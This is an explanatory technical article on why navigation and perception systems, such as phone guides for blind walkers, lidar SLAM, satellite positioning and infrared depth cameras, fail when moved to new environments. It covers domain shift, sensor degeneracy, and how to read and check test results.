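# Why a perception or navigation system that works in one environment may fail in another

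## Why a system that passed its test can fail in other surroundings

Perception and navigation systems sense the surroundings of a machine or a person and work out a way through them. Delivery robots, self-driving cars, drones and phone apps for blind pedestrians all depend on such systems. Developers test them before release, but only on certain streets, in certain weather and with certain people holding the device. In deployment, meaning actual use as opposed to training or testing, a system can end up in places that have little in common with the test site.

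Operating conditions are the places, light, weather, sounds, devices and users that a system is supposed to handle. The vehicle industry calls them the operational design domain. A system may perform very well under its test conditions and badly under slightly different ones, and the test result usually does not show this.

Walking guides for blind people show the problem well. Researchers have tried several with blind users, some on streets and some in buildings. Errors are serious because a blind traveller cannot see that the app has the wrong platform.

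### From sensor to spoken instruction

In *InSight*, Zheng, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe an iPhone app for walking in unfamiliar streets. The user wears the phone on the chest, and its camera, satellite receiver, compass and depth sensor take raw measurements (sensing). The app uses these to work out where the phone is and which way it faces (localisation), and which objects are ahead and how far away they are (recognition). It then plots a route on a street map and speaks the next step, such as "turn to two o'clock" (planning).

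Each stage relies on the output of earlier stages without checking it, so an early error carries through to the instructions the user hears. *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number* (Mallak and Maalouf, 2026) describes the same weakness in driving systems built from separate modules, where errors compound. InSight gives clock directions relative to the way the walker faces, so a compass error of 30 degrees shifts every instruction by one hour on the clock face, even if the route is correct.

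Position errors also cause direction errors, which can be larger when the next target is closer. If the estimated position is off by e metres and the target is d metres away, the announced direction can be wrong by up to arcsin(e/d). With a 5 m position error, the direction can be off by up to about 14 degrees when the target is 20 m away, and by up to 56 degrees when it is 6 m away, which is enough to send someone into a wall.

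Ren, Lam and colleagues (2023), in *Experiments with RouteNav*, tested a different phone guide at the Palo Alto Transit Center in California, where targets are often that close. The center has rail platforms, bus stops and a pedestrian underpass. Seven blind people walked three routes of 130 to 225 m. RouteNav combines satellite positioning with odometry and does not use the camera. Odometry estimates position by adding up small measured movements, so errors accumulate. A neural network called RoNIN estimates the walker's velocity from the phone's motion sensors 25 times a second. The app keeps 750 guesses about where the walker is and moves each of them by that velocity plus a little random noise. It deletes any guess that crosses a wall on its map and gives extra weight to guesses near the satellite position. It then takes the walker's position to be where the guesses cluster most densely.

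### What changes at the station entrance

When someone follows a guide of either kind from the street into a station, roofs and walls block the satellite signal, so one input degrades or disappears. The camera also has trouble at the door. In *Benchmarking Egocentric Visual-Inertial SLAM at City Scale*, Krishnan, Liu and colleagues (2025) recorded 63 walks and rides through Zurich with camera glasses and found that passing between indoors and outdoors often left images too bright or too dark. The light may stay dim inside.

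Accuracy that is good enough in the street may not be good enough in a station, even with the same sensor, because the distances are smaller. The tunnelled ramps at Palo Alto are about 2.5 m wide. A position error of 4 m on a broad pavement still leaves the estimate on or near the right pavement, but in the station it can place the estimate outside the tunnel or on a walkway parallel to the correct ramp.

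A new environment may also have different surfaces. Many camera-based trackers follow distinctive points from one image to the next, and a plain painted wall has few. *Indoor Navigation*, by Bekteshi and Pascarelli, lists reflective surfaces and low light as problems for camera tracking, and featureless corridors as a problem for lidar, which measures distances by timing reflected laser pulses. The paper is a narrative review without a systematic search, so it is reasonable evidence of which problems can occur but poor evidence of how often they do.

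Echo and noise can also interfere with a system that relies on sound. InSight accepts a spoken destination, but echo in a hall or tunnel distorts the speech the phone has to recognise. At Palo Alto, diesel trains and a busy road beside the underpass made the station noisy. Participants could still hear spoken directions through bone-conduction headphones, but one reported that traffic noise sometimes drowned out the tone that confirmed the right direction, though he could still feel the vibration that accompanied it.

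Crowds block the camera's view and the walker's path. Ren and colleagues ran their tests at weekends to avoid commuters, a sensible precaution with blind participants near railway tracks. The station still had plenty of people walking, cycling and sitting in it, but the results don't cover a weekday rush hour.

The last change is in how the user carries the phone. A person who held it in front of them on the street may pocket it to get out a ticket, or take a call. *Smartphone Indoor Localization Enhanced by Hierarchical Multi-Sensor Context Recognition* (Feng, Weng and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes five carrying modes, among them holding, calling, swinging the arm and keeping the phone in a pocket, and treats each as a different source of drift in the motion estimate. Ren and colleagues, by contrast, describe RoNIN's output as largely independent of how the phone is positioned, so that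 users may carry it wherever they like. But all seven of their participants walked with the phone in the hand, so the station trial does not test that claim.

### Missing information and misread information

These changes cause failure in two ways that need different remedies. The sensor may no longer receive the information the task requires, or the measurements may still contain that information but the trained model produces the wrong output from them.

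A system can fail because its sensor does not record the information it needs. If a phone receives exactly the same readings at two platforms, any model, however large, must give the same answer at both. If users stand on each platform equally often, that answer will be wrong at least half the time. More training data from the same sensor won't help, because the readings fit both platforms equally well. The 2026 paper *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* allows for causes that the input does not record by treating the right answer as a probability distribution given the input, instead of a fixed function of it.

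RouteNav had a similar problem at the tunnel entrances, where its position estimates tended to split into two clusters, one inside the tunnel and one beside it. The phone's altimeter might have shown which cluster was right, but its error varied from trial to trial. Most blind people can hear whether they are in a narrow tunnel, so Ren and colleagues had the app present the walker with a yes-or-no question and correct its position from the answer. Six of the seven participants found both tunnel entrances. The answers helped by giving the app a new source of information, based on the same acoustics that make speech recognition difficult.

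A system can also fail by misreading its sensor data. One participant walked fast through the underpass with her guide dog, and RoNIN underestimated her speed. The estimated position fell further behind her until the app could not recover, and an experimenter had to walk her to the platform. RoNIN overestimated another participant's speed. The motion sensors were working in both cases. The network may have been trained on too few people who walk like these two, but Ren and colleagues did not retrain it to find out.

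Feng and colleagues provide better evidence that this kind of error can be at least partly corrected with data the phone already collects. They left RoNIN unchanged and trained a small additional network to correct its position estimates, using the carrying mode that their software inferred from the phone's sensors. On an 80-second indoor route with several changes of carrying mode, the median position error fell from 6.5 m to 3.9 m.

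Accidental correlations are a common cause of misreading. *Robustness, Evaluation and Adaptation of Machine Learning Models in the Wild* (2023) describes inputs containing features specific to one domain that correlate with the right answer only in that domain. For example, a path detector trained on streets might learn that a row of parked cars marks the edge of the walkable area. On a railway platform, where there are no parked cars, it could miss the edge and the drop beyond it.

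Investigators who keep the raw recordings from a failed run can check whether a person or a slower, stronger algorithm can get the right answer from them. If so, the model misread the data, and retraining is worth trying. If not, that doesn't quite prove the information is missing, but it is a good reason to add another sensor, get a better map or ask the user.

### Domain shift and its three forms

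Machine-learning researchers describe the general problem with probabilities. Let x stand for what the sensors deliver and y for the right answer, such as the true position or "there is a person ahead". P(x, y) then gives the probability of each combination of the two. Domain shift is a difference between the conditions of training or testing and those of use; for someone judging a finished system, the comparison that counts is

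P_test(x, y) ≠ P_deployment(x, y).

*Robustness, Evaluation and Adaptation of Machine Learning Models in the Wild* uses "domain shift" only for changes in the inputs, while *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023) uses it for any difference between the two joint distributions. The broader sense suits navigation better, because more than the inputs changes at a station entrance.

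The joint probability of an input and its answer is P(x), how often each input occurs, times P(y | x), the probability of each answer given that input. When P(x) changes and P(y | x) does not, the change is called covariate shift. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the example of a classifier that learns to tell cats from dogs in photographs and then has to sort cartoons, where a cat is still a cat but looks different. In navigation, InSight's online mode matches camera images to a street map. On its benchmark, the matching software placed the camera within 3 m of its true position in 74% of images, compared with 67% in a city that was absent from the training data. The share of images with a heading error under 5 degrees fell from 90% to 80%. These losses are modest, but they come from moving between one set of streets and another. A station concourse differs much more from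 a street, and matching against a street map may not work there at all.

In label shift, the frequencies of the answers, P(y), change, but each answer still produces the same kind of input. Suppose, for illustration, that a detector misses one person in ten both on a quiet pavement and in a busy concourse. If 50 of every 1,000 pavement images contain a person in the walker's path, the detector misses 5 of them. If 500 of every 1,000 concourse images do, it misses 50. The walker meets ten times as many people without warning in the concourse, even though the detector is no worse there.

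Concept shift is the worst of these. The input stays the same but the right answer changes, so P(y | x) itself is different. This happened with the satellite positions at Palo Alto. A phone reports each position with a radius of uncertainty, and an app has to decide how far to trust it. In one example from Ren and colleagues, the phone reported a radius of 14.5 m and the true error was 10.5 m, which is within the radius. In another, it reported 5.4 m and the true error was 36.5 m. A small radius is a good sign of accuracy under an open sky but may not be beside a station building. RouteNav ignores satellite positions with a radius above 10 m, so it would discard the better of these two positions and keep the worse one, unless the walker was in a zone that a site survey had already marked as unusable. For one participant, a long run of wrong positions with small reported radii moved all of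 the app's guesses across the tracks to the opposite platform.

*Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* considers almost every real case an unknown mixture of all three forms, and the walk into the station is certainly one. Distinguishing them is still useful because their remedies differ. More varied training images can help with unfamiliar inputs. If frequencies have changed, a different alarm threshold may be enough. When the meaning of an input has changed, old test data are misleading, and someone has to collect new measurements and label them with the correct answers.

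### From indoors to outdoors

Whether navigation is harder indoors or outdoors depends on what the system relies on. RouteNav relies heavily on walls, because it can delete any guess about the user's position that passes through one. At one end of the station building, the route turned through open space with poor satellite reception and no walls nearby, so the guesses spread out. Three of the seven participants needed help from an experimenter there. An app tuned in corridors would have the same problem in car parks and public squares.

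Indoor assumptions can also introduce new errors. Feng and colleagues correct the walker's heading by pulling it towards the nearest corridor direction on the floor plan. If the measured heading is within 20 degrees of a corridor, the software removes 60% of the difference. This is sensible in a corridor, because people walk along corridors and most of the deviation is sensor drift. But if someone crossed a wide hall at a true angle of 15 degrees to the main axis, the rule would change a correct heading of 15 degrees to 6, and after 50 m the estimate would be nearly 8 m off. The software tries to detect whether the user is indoors before applying the correction, but this would not prevent the error in a large concourse, which is indoors but is not a corridor.

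Sensors can also work well in one environment and fail in another. Some depth cameras project infrared light and work well in a dim room, but direct sunlight can swamp them.

### Reading a test result

A success rate is the share of runs in which the system completes its task by a stated criterion, and the criterion matters as much as the percentage. For InSight, a run succeeded if the walker stopped within 5 m of the destination. In the app's better mode, the success rate was 86%, or 18 of 21 participants. A 5 m margin is reasonable for finding a shop door, but in a station it could span the gap between two platforms. Zheng and colleagues also tested each version of the guide in its own outdoor area, to stop participants learning the route. The 86% therefore applies only to one version in one area, and part of its lead over the alternatives could come from differences between the streets.

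The result of the Palo Alto trial depends heavily on how success is defined. Participants completed 19 of 21 attempted walks, or 90%, and location tracking broke down badly in the other two. But experimenters also stepped in at difficult spots, and according to the published table, six of the seven participants received directions from an experimenter at least once. The seventh walked past the entrance to a ramp, and an experimenter had to remind him that the app had announced it. If success means reaching the destination with the app alone, nobody managed all three routes. *All the Way There and Back* (Tsai, Elyasi and colleagues, 2024) reports that seven blind participants successfully completed their indoor paths with a phone in the pocket, but also that the app had to be restarted for three of them on one path. A blind person alone in a strange building would probably disagree with a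 developer about whether a restart counts as a failure.

Position error is the distance between the estimated and true positions at a given moment. Different summaries of this error can give very different figures for the same walk. On a 230-second route across two floors, Feng and colleagues measured a median error of 8.0 m for conventional step counting, but a root-mean-square error, which gives large errors more weight, of 17.7 m. The estimate was within 8 m half of the time, but sometimes very far off. They also shifted and rotated each estimated path to fit the true one before measuring the error. This is normal practice for comparing methods, but it removes any constant offset, which would remain for someone navigating a station.

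Both kinds of figure are averages over the places where the test happened. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* writes a whole data distribution as a weighted mixture of domains, and failure rates combine in the same way:

overall failure rate = sum over environments of (share of use × failure rate there).

Suppose a guide fails on 2% of outdoor runs and 20% of indoor runs. The developer does 90% of the test runs outdoors, but customers do 60% of their walking indoors.

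Test: 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 20% = 3.8%

Use: 0.4 × 2% + 0.6 × 20% = 12.8%

The failure rate more than triples, even though the guide and its performance in each environment have not changed. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) calls this sub-population shift, in which the environments stay the same and only their shares differ. It is the most benign kind of shift because buyers can quickly recalculate the overall rate using their own shares, provided the developer publishes the rate for each environment and not only the 3.8%.

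The formula assumes that each environment's failure rate is the same in use as in the test, so a 20% rate measured in quiet stations is a poor guide to the rate in crowded ones. It also assumes that each run takes place in a single environment, but a journey from street to platform includes both street and station, and it fails if either leg fails. If failures on the two legs are independent, 1 − 0.98 × 0.80, or 21.6%, of journeys fail, not counting any failures at the door.

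If the developer made no indoor runs, the results can't be reweighted for a customer who also walks indoors. The report would show an honestly measured failure rate of 2%, but only for outdoor runs. For a customer who walks outdoors 40% of the time and indoors 60%, outdoor failures contribute 0.8 percentage points to the overall rate, and indoor failures could contribute anything from zero to 60. The customer's failure rate is therefore between 0.8% and 60.8%, and more outdoor runs would hardly narrow that range.

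## Checking satellite positioning, laser scanners and infrared depth cameras

A buyer with only outdoor results can still foresee some indoor failures, because each sensor depends on particular features of its surroundings. A satellite receiver needs a clear view of the sky. A laser scanner needs surfaces that face in enough different directions, and an infrared depth camera needs its own light to stand out against daylight. By walking through a site with these needs in mind, the buyer can see where to test first, but can't work out a failure rate.

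### Satellite positioning

Each navigation satellite broadcasts where it is and when its signal left. The receiver multiplies the travel time by the speed of light to get a distance. Light covers 30 cm in a nanosecond, so the cheap clock in a phone is far too inaccurate for this, and the receiver has to work out its own clock error along with its position. For a satellite at the known position s_i, the measured distance is

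ρ_i = |x − s_i| + c·b,

where x is the receiver's position, b is its clock error and c is the speed of light. Three coordinates and a clock error make four unknowns, so the receiver needs at least four satellites.

GPS satellites orbit about 20,000 km up, and their basic civilian signal reaches the ground with a power of around 10⁻¹⁶ watts, which is below the receiver's own electronic noise. The receiver can find the signal only because it knows the code that the satellite repeats, and it can tolerate only limited further loss. Engineers measure losses in decibels, where a 10 dB loss leaves a tenth of the power and a 20 dB loss leaves a hundredth. If a roof caused a 15 dB loss and an inner wall another 10 dB, about 0.3% of the power would remain. Timber and plasterboard block little of the signal, while reinforced concrete and metal-coated glass block much more, so a single figure for "indoors"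 would be a poor guide to the loss in a particular station. Many Android phones can log the strength of each satellite's signal, so a tester can check a building by carrying one through it.

A reflected signal is harder to notice than a lost one. Suppose a tall building blocks a walker's direct line to a satellite, but the signal passes over the roof and bounces back off the building across the street. If the satellite is at elevation θ, in a direction perpendicular to the street, and the reflecting wall is d metres from the walker, the signal travels an extra 2d·cos θ metres. For a wall 15 m away and an elevation of 45 degrees, that is 21 m. The receiver has no direct signal to compare it with, so it uses a distance that is 21 m too long and can give a steady, plausible position on the wrong side of the street.

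Dubiner, Ren and Manduchi (2026), in *Accurate Pedestrian Tracking in Urban Canyons*, measured how often this kind of problem occurs. An experimenter carried an iPhone 13 along six routes of 309 to 644 m in downtown San Francisco. Four ran between tall buildings, and two were in the open but roofed bus hub of the Salesforce Transit Center. The experimenter tapped the phone at each marked waypoint. The researchers assumed a straight walk at a steady pace between taps, so the reference positions there are approximate.

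With satellite positions alone, the median error was 13.6 m, and a tenth of the errors exceeded 48.2 m. The pavement nearest the reported position was in the right block and on the right side of the street for only 47% of footsteps. An error of 13.6 m can make the direction to a target 20 m away wrong by up to 43 degrees, according to the formula in the previous section.

The median satellite positioning error was 8.1 m across the street and 6.2 m along it. Buildings on both sides hide the satellites needed to fix the position across the street, while the view along it stays open. Error across the street also matters more to a blind walker, who may tolerate being told about a crossing a few metres early but has to know which side of the road they are on.

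Satellite errors also varied widely by route, averaging about 10 m on the one in the Financial District and almost 30 m on one of the two under the roof. Adding motion sensors and a street map raised the share of footsteps placed on the correct pavement to 80%, although the researchers entered the starting point and direction by hand. When they used the map to stop the tracker from placing the experimenter in the roadway outside marked crossings, its median error rose from 11.3 m to 43.8 m, because the experimenter had crossed in other places.

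All this comes from one city and one phone model, but it's still good evidence that "outdoors" is too broad a category for satellite positioning. A receiver that works well in a park can fail between towers a few streets away. The phone's uncertainty radius may not reveal the failure, since the radii in Palo Alto were small even when the errors were large. A better check is to stand at surveyed points on both sides of a street and log the phone's position at several times of day, because the satellites move.

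### Indoor substitutes and the doorway

Indoors, other signals can replace the satellites, but almost all of them require somebody to prepare the building.

| Method | What the device measures | Preparation | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wi-Fi fingerprinting | Strength of the signals from nearby access points | Record the strengths at many known positions | Staff move or replace access points, or a crowd absorbs the signals, and the survey no longer fits |
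| Bluetooth beacons | Strength of the signals from small transmitters | Install the beacons, record their positions and replace batteries | A dead beacon leaves a gap; a body in the way makes a beacon seem farther off |
| Ultra-wideband | Travel time of very short radio pulses | Install anchors and survey their positions; the device needs a matching radio | A wall blocks the direct pulse and a reflected one gives too long a distance |
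| Magnetic map | Distortions of the Earth's field near steel | Walk the building and record the field along each route | Lifts, trains and moved steel change the field; separate places can give the same reading |

Bekteshi and Pascarelli rate the accuracy of Wi-Fi fingerprinting as low to moderate and list the need for a prior survey as its limitation. Ultra-wideband can be much more precise, but Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Degeneracy-Orthogonal Geometric Constraints for LiDAR SLAM*, consider the anchors it needs impractical in long or unexplored tunnels because someone has to install them first. A guide that works very well in one airport may therefore be unable to find its position in another that has not been surveyed or fitted with anchors. Buyers should ask whether the developer surveyed the test building, how long ago, and who will repeat the survey after a refurbishment.

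The doorway is a separate problem because the device has to switch between satellite and indoor positioning while both are poor. Satellite signals fade and reflect off the façade, and indoor signals may not yet be strong enough. If the software switches too late, it keeps using a bad satellite position indoors. If it switches whenever one signal briefly looks stronger, the position may jump back and forth.

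Motion sensors can bridge the gap, but they only measure changes and must start from a known position and direction. Dubiner and colleagues suggest starting from a satellite position with a small uncertainty radius, which is risky beside a station wall. An error in the starting direction is worse than one in position, because its effect grows as the user walks. A test should therefore include walking through the door in both directions, at different speeds and with a pause on the threshold, because runs that begin after the position has settled indoors will not reveal this failure.

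### How a laser scanner measures movement

A lidar supplies its own light and works in darkness and under a roof. It usually tracks movement by scan matching, which fits each new set of measured points to the surfaces it has already scanned. The usual algorithm is iterative closest point (ICP). The software starts with a guess of how far the scanner has moved and pairs each point with the nearest known surface. It then calculates the small movement that would bring the points closest to their surfaces, applies it, and repeats until the estimate settles.

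In the common "point-to-plane" version, only the distance at right angles to the surface counts. Let n_i be the surface normal at point i, meaning an arrow of length 1 that points straight out of the surface, and let r_i be the point's distance from that surface. If the scanner's estimated position shifts by t, the distance becomes r_i + n_iᵀt. Leaving rotation aside, the software looks for the t that minimises the sum of (r_i + n_iᵀt)² over all points. Setting the derivative to zero gives

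A t = −Σ r_i n_i, where A = Σ n_i n_iᵀ.

The matrix A shows how well the surroundings determine the position in each direction. For any direction u of length 1, uᵀAu = Σ (n_iᵀu)², which is large if many surfaces face along u and zero if all of them are parallel to u. The eigenvalues of A are the values of this sum along three perpendicular directions, and the smallest corresponds to the direction in which the position is least certain.

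Take a corridor with 1,000 points on the side walls, 500 on the floor and none on surfaces that face along the corridor. With x along the corridor, y across it and z upwards,

A = diag(0, 1000, 500).

The eigenvalue for x is zero because the scanner could slide a metre down the corridor and every point would still lie exactly on its wall or floor. This is called degeneracy, which means that the measurements don't determine movement in some direction. The software still outputs a value for x, which *Degenerate in Whose Frame?* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) attributes to the initial guess or to noise. A good fit between the scans doesn't show that this value is right, because the fit is equally good at every position along the corridor.

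If a door frame adds 10 points that face along the corridor, the matrix becomes diag(10, 1000, 500) and x has a solution. In theory, ten points are plenty. With an independent random error of 2 cm in each distance, the standard error along the corridor is 2/√10, or about 0.6 cm, compared with 0.06 cm across it.

In practice, the software has to estimate the normals from noisy points, and errors in the normals add false information. In *Probabilistic Degeneracy Detection for Point-to-Plane Error Minimization*, Hatleskog and Alexis (2024) calculate that if a normal is off by a random angle with a standard deviation of σ radians, its point adds about σ² of false information in every direction along its own surface. They discard normals with a σ above 0.1, or about 6 degrees. At that limit, the 1,500 wall and floor points would add 1,500 × 0.01 = 15 to the entry for x. An empty corridor would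 then have an eigenvalue of 15 instead of zero, which is more than the 10 that the real door frame contributes.

Identical doors can also make the software settle firmly on the wrong position. If its initial guess is off by more than half the distance between two adjacent door frames, it may match one frame to its neighbour.

Rotation adds three more unknowns, so real systems use a six-by-six matrix. Kim and colleagues point out that in a horseshoe-shaped tunnel only travel along the axis is undetermined. In a round pipe, rotation about the axis is also undetermined. Flat open ground is worse. At a construction site in Switzerland, Hatleskog and Alexis had a robot turn in places where little but the ground was in view. The ground alone fixes height and tilt but leaves both horizontal directions and the heading undetermined, so a lidar system tuned indoors can fail in an empty car park.

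### Tests for degeneracy and why their thresholds are disputed

The simplest test flags a direction as unreliable when its eigenvalue falls below a threshold. *LP-ICP* (2025) compares the eigenvalue to stiffness: where it is small, a slight disturbance in the measurements shifts the solution a long way. Another test uses the condition number, which *DAMM-LOAM* (Chandna and Kaushal, 2025) defines as the largest eigenvalue divided by the smallest. It is infinite for the empty corridor and 1000/10 = 100 once the door frame is in view.

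Both numbers can change a lot when the risk hardly changes. A scanner that records twice as many points of the same corridor doubles every eigenvalue, so a threshold that suited the old scanner may be too lenient for the new one. The condition number stays the same when every eigenvalue doubles, but it changes when only some surfaces gain points. If the scanner picks up 10,000 wall points instead of 1,000 and the same 10 on the door frame, the condition number rises from 100 to 1,000, although the door frame fixes the position as well as before. *X-ICP* (Tuna, Nubert and colleagues, 2022) calls such thresholds heuristic and hard to generalise for much the same reason.

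Hatleskog and Alexis provide the clearest measurements of this. They tried the standard eigenvalue threshold at four sites and looked for the setting that worked best at each:

- 24 at the construction site
- 150 in an underground mine
- 0 in a cylindrical tank
- 123 in a bicycle tunnel

The researchers used the same type of robot and lidar at the first two sites, but they used half the lidar's field of view at the construction site and all of it in the mine. That difference would justify doubling the threshold from 24 to 48, but not raising it to 150. The threshold of 0 in the tank means that the test never flagged anything, so the robot did better there without it. In the bicycle tunnel, even the tuned version underestimated the length of a 500 m stretch by about 110 m.

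Their method estimates the noise from the lidar's datasheet and treats a direction as reliable only if the real information is probably at least ten times larger than the noise. It showed no visible drift at any of the four sites and needed no retuning between sites with similar equipment. However, only the mine had accurate reference positions. The mean error there was 0.04 m, compared with 0.57 m for the standard threshold set at 48. To study the problem in the tank and at the construction site, the researchers had to halve the lidar's field of view. The full view at the construction site was only mildly affected. A robot whose own body blocks half of its lidar's view is therefore at greater risk than one with the same lidar on a clear mast.

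Rotation also makes the thresholds harder to set, because the rotational part of the six-by-six matrix has units of square metres relative to the translational part. Measuring in centimetres instead of metres can therefore change which eigenvalue is the smallest. *Degeneracy-Resilient Teach and Repeat for Geometrically Challenging Environments Using FMCW Lidar* (Papais, Zhao and Barfoot, 2026) rescales the two parts before comparing each eigenvalue with the largest.

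Zhang and colleagues tested this kind of rescaling and several other normalisations in simulated corridors, where the number of undetermined directions is known from the geometry. A straight rectangular corridor has one, a round corridor has two and a right-angled corner has none. The tests covered nine combinations of noise and point spacing. None of the existing normalisations had a single threshold that gave the right count in all nine.

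Their alternative divides the movement that the matching can detect by the total movement of the measured surfaces. The result lies between 0 and 1, and they set the threshold at 0.01. For the corridor with the door frame, again ignoring rotation, the value is 10/1,510, or about 0.007, which is below the threshold, so the test would still flag it. But any threshold from 0.0053 to 0.083 gave the right counts in their simulations, and at 0.006 the same corridor would pass. The new measure makes it easier to reuse a threshold at another site, but someone still has to decide how much detectable movement is enough.

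They also found that the answer can depend on the point from which the software describes the scene, such as the lidar itself or the centre of the vehicle. Shifting this point by 0.1 m, a typical distance between the two, changed the yes-or-no warning from the standard eigenvalue test in only about 0.1% of cases, but it changed the correction to the robot's position by more than 1 mm in 44.5% of cases. Most of these differences hardly matter, since the median was 0.7 mm, but the largest was 0.87 m. For a slow robot in a wide tunnel, this effect matters much less than the missing information itself.

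No test can supply that information. In *D2-LIO*, Yao, Wang and Chang (2025) attribute this part of the problem to the geometry of the place and say that no algorithm can control it. With a good test, the software stops relying on its lidar in one direction, and it must then estimate movement in that direction from another sensor.

### Results from tunnels and corridors

The most recognisable symptom is that a moving robot appears, from its lidar data, to be standing still. Zhang and colleagues matched pairs of scans taken about a second apart in three tunnels and a corridor, starting each match from the guess that nothing had moved. The median true movement was 0.85 m, but the median estimate was 0.03 m. Real systems start from a better guess, usually from motion sensors. The test deliberately left this out, so it shows what the lidar contributes on its own.

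Adding motion sensors to lidar does not always prevent failure. In *DGV-DLIVO*, Zhang (2026) pushed a cart 40 m along a hydropower tunnel past wall markers 2 m apart. The position estimates from FAST-LIO2 and DLIO, two widely used systems that combine lidar with motion sensors, stayed near the start or drifted backwards, and finished with errors of 36 m and 39 m. Three systems that added or substituted a camera failed in other ways: one estimate oscillated near the start, one covered only 23 m and one followed a curve. The test is very useful for showing how such systems can fail, but it was a single run in a tunnel chosen for its difficulty, and its purpose was to showcase a new method, whose estimate finished 3.5 m too far along.

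In a finished map, the same failure appears as a tunnel that is too short or as one wall drawn twice. Without any knowledge of eigenvalues, a buyer can detect the shortening in a few minutes by measuring a corridor with a tape and comparing its length with the map.

The texture of a tunnel's walls can greatly affect the accuracy of lidar positioning. Kim and colleagues used recordings from tunnels built of repeated concrete rings and from excavated tunnels with irregular rock and supports. On one of the excavated routes, the same lidar and motion-sensor software had a root-mean-square error of less than 0.2 m with all three scanners tested. In the ringed tunnels, its error was between 0.5 m and 2.5 m on six recordings and between 45 m and 133 m on the other four. The six recordings with smaller errors were made with a different scanner from the other four, but they were also separate runs,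 so the scanner may not be the cause.

Many robots use SLAM (simultaneous localisation and mapping), which builds a map while tracking the robot's position in it. When the robot returns to a place it has seen before, the software can recognise the place and correct the accumulated drift. Repetition can also make this correction fail, because in a ringed tunnel the software may mistake one ring for another. Kim and colleagues tried two general place-recognition methods on a recording with an error of only 0.9 m, and false matches raised the error to more than 100 m. Their own method compares fine irregularities around the rings and rejects doubtful matches. It cut the worst error from 133 m to 4 m, but only because the robot came back through the same tunnel.

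Building corridors are easier than tunnels, but the choice of software still matters a great deal in them. Chandna and Kaushal list the mean position errors of seven methods on one recording of a long corridor. The errors range from 1.5 m for their own method to 44 m, with plain point-to-plane matching at 33 m. Some of the comparison figures come from an earlier paper, and developers can tune their own method more carefully than a competitor's, so the exact order deserves little weight, but the range is too wide to dismiss. X-ICP has a built-in degeneracy test, yet in a zigzag corridor it was off by as much as 9.5 m, while another lidar method, DLO, was never off by more than about 1 m. Chandna and Kaushal also remark that some methods perform exceptionally well outdoors and fail indoors.

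However, being indoors is a poor predictor of lidar failure by itself. *Odyssey* (2025), a collection of driving recordings, includes tunnels and indoor parking garages. Several leading lidar methods failed or lost accuracy in the tunnels, while the garages were not noticeably harder than ordinary roads. This fits the matrix A, because a garage has pillars, ramps and end walls that face in every direction, while a tunnel has few surfaces that face along the road. A more useful predictor for a new site is how far the robot will travel without detecting a surface that faces along its path.

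### Glass and mirrors

Lidar often misses glass because it measures the distance to whatever sends its light back. When the beam hits an ordinary pane at a right angle, each face reflects about 4% of the light and most of the rest passes through, so the scanner may measure the furniture behind the glass instead. When the beam hits at a slant, the small reflected part bounces away from the scanner, and if nothing behind the pane returns enough light, the scanner gets no measurement. Software that treats a missing measurement as open space will plan a path through a glass door.

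A mirror can make a laser scanner map rooms that don't exist. If a scanner is 3 m from a mirror and a pillar stands 2 m in front of the same mirror, light reflected off the mirror to the pillar travels 5 m each way when its path is perpendicular to the glass. The software calculates position only from the light's direction and travel time, so it places a second pillar 2 m behind the mirror. Polished metal and still water can have the same effect.

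Glass and mirrors can also make degeneracy worse. If the side walls of the corridor were glass, many of the 1,000 points that fix the robot's position across the corridor could disappear or end up on objects behind the wall. Bekteshi and Pascarelli list reflections among the weaknesses of lidar mapping. A tester can drive the robot slowly towards each large pane or mirror, once straight on and once at an angle, with someone ready to stop it. The tester can then compare the map with the floor plan. Frosted strips or stickers at lidar height help, but a test in a building that has them is weak evidence of how the robot will perform in a building without them.

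### Infrared depth cameras in sunlight

Infrared depth cameras lose range in sunlight because they have to distinguish the infrared light they emit from the large amount in sunlight. Some models project a pattern of dots and calculate depth from how the pattern shifts. Others flood the scene with rapidly varying light and measure how long it takes to return.

Distance makes the contest worse. The projected light spreads out, so the amount that falls on each patch of wall drops with the square of the distance d. Sunlight on the same wall is equally bright wherever the camera stands. The camera can subtract a steady background, but not its random fluctuations, which grow with the square root of the background B. If the camera needs its signal to exceed those fluctuations by a fixed factor, then

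1/d² ∝ √B, so maximum range ∝ B^(−1/4).

If a camera reaches 5 m indoors, its range outdoors falls to about 1.3 m when the infrared background is 200 times stronger, and to 0.5 m when it is 10,000 times stronger. The larger ratio is plausible because LED lamps give off very little infrared. These figures are for an ideal camera in which background light is the main source of noise both indoors and outdoors. A real camera may do worse, since strong sunlight can saturate a pixel and make measurement impossible.

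Designers can reduce interference from sunlight by adding a narrow filter that blocks most wavelengths other than the camera's own. Many cameras also use light near 940 nanometres, where water vapour in the air absorbs part of the sunlight. Lidar works better outdoors because it concentrates its light in narrow beams and short pulses. Depth cameras with two infrared lenses can also estimate depth by comparing the two images, as human vision does. When daylight makes the projected dots fade, these cameras can use the natural texture of a surface instead, so they may get a depth reading from a rough stone wall but none from a smooth white wall beside it.

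The failure usually appears as holes in the depth image, though scattered wrong distances can also occur. As with glass, the danger depends on how the software handles these errors. A drone that treats a hole as empty space will fly into the wall, while one that treats it as a possible obstacle will stop, which is safer but still a failed run.

To check a depth camera, a tester can place a matt board at 1 m intervals and record, at each distance, the share of the board's pixels that have a reading and how far those readings are from the true distance. The tests should cover indoor light, open shade, direct sun on the board and low sun shining into the lens. They should use both a dark board and a pale one, because dark surfaces return less of the camera's light. A separate test at night is useful because a camera that is nearly useless in a sunny street may work there after dark. Indoors,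 a patch of sun below a glass roof can stop the camera from detecting a bench that it detected in the morning.

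## Checking position tracking by camera

Sunlight interferes much less with an ordinary camera than with an infrared depth camera, because an ordinary camera doesn't send out light. Cameras are also small and cheap, so many drones, phones and headsets use them to track their position. They usually do this by visual odometry, in which software works out how the camera has moved from one image to the next and adds up the movements. Visual odometry needs a scene with enough visible detail and enough light to record that detail sharply. A person or robot entering a building can lose both.

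### Finding and matching points

The software first searches each image for distinctive points. A small patch is useful if shifting it slightly in any direction would change its content, as at the corner of a window frame. On a straight edge, a shift along the edge changes nothing, much as a lidar scan fits equally well anywhere along a plain corridor. On a blank wall, no shift changes anything. In a freshly painted corridor, most of the usable points may be on door frames and signs, and there may be none in view when the camera turns to face the wall from close up.

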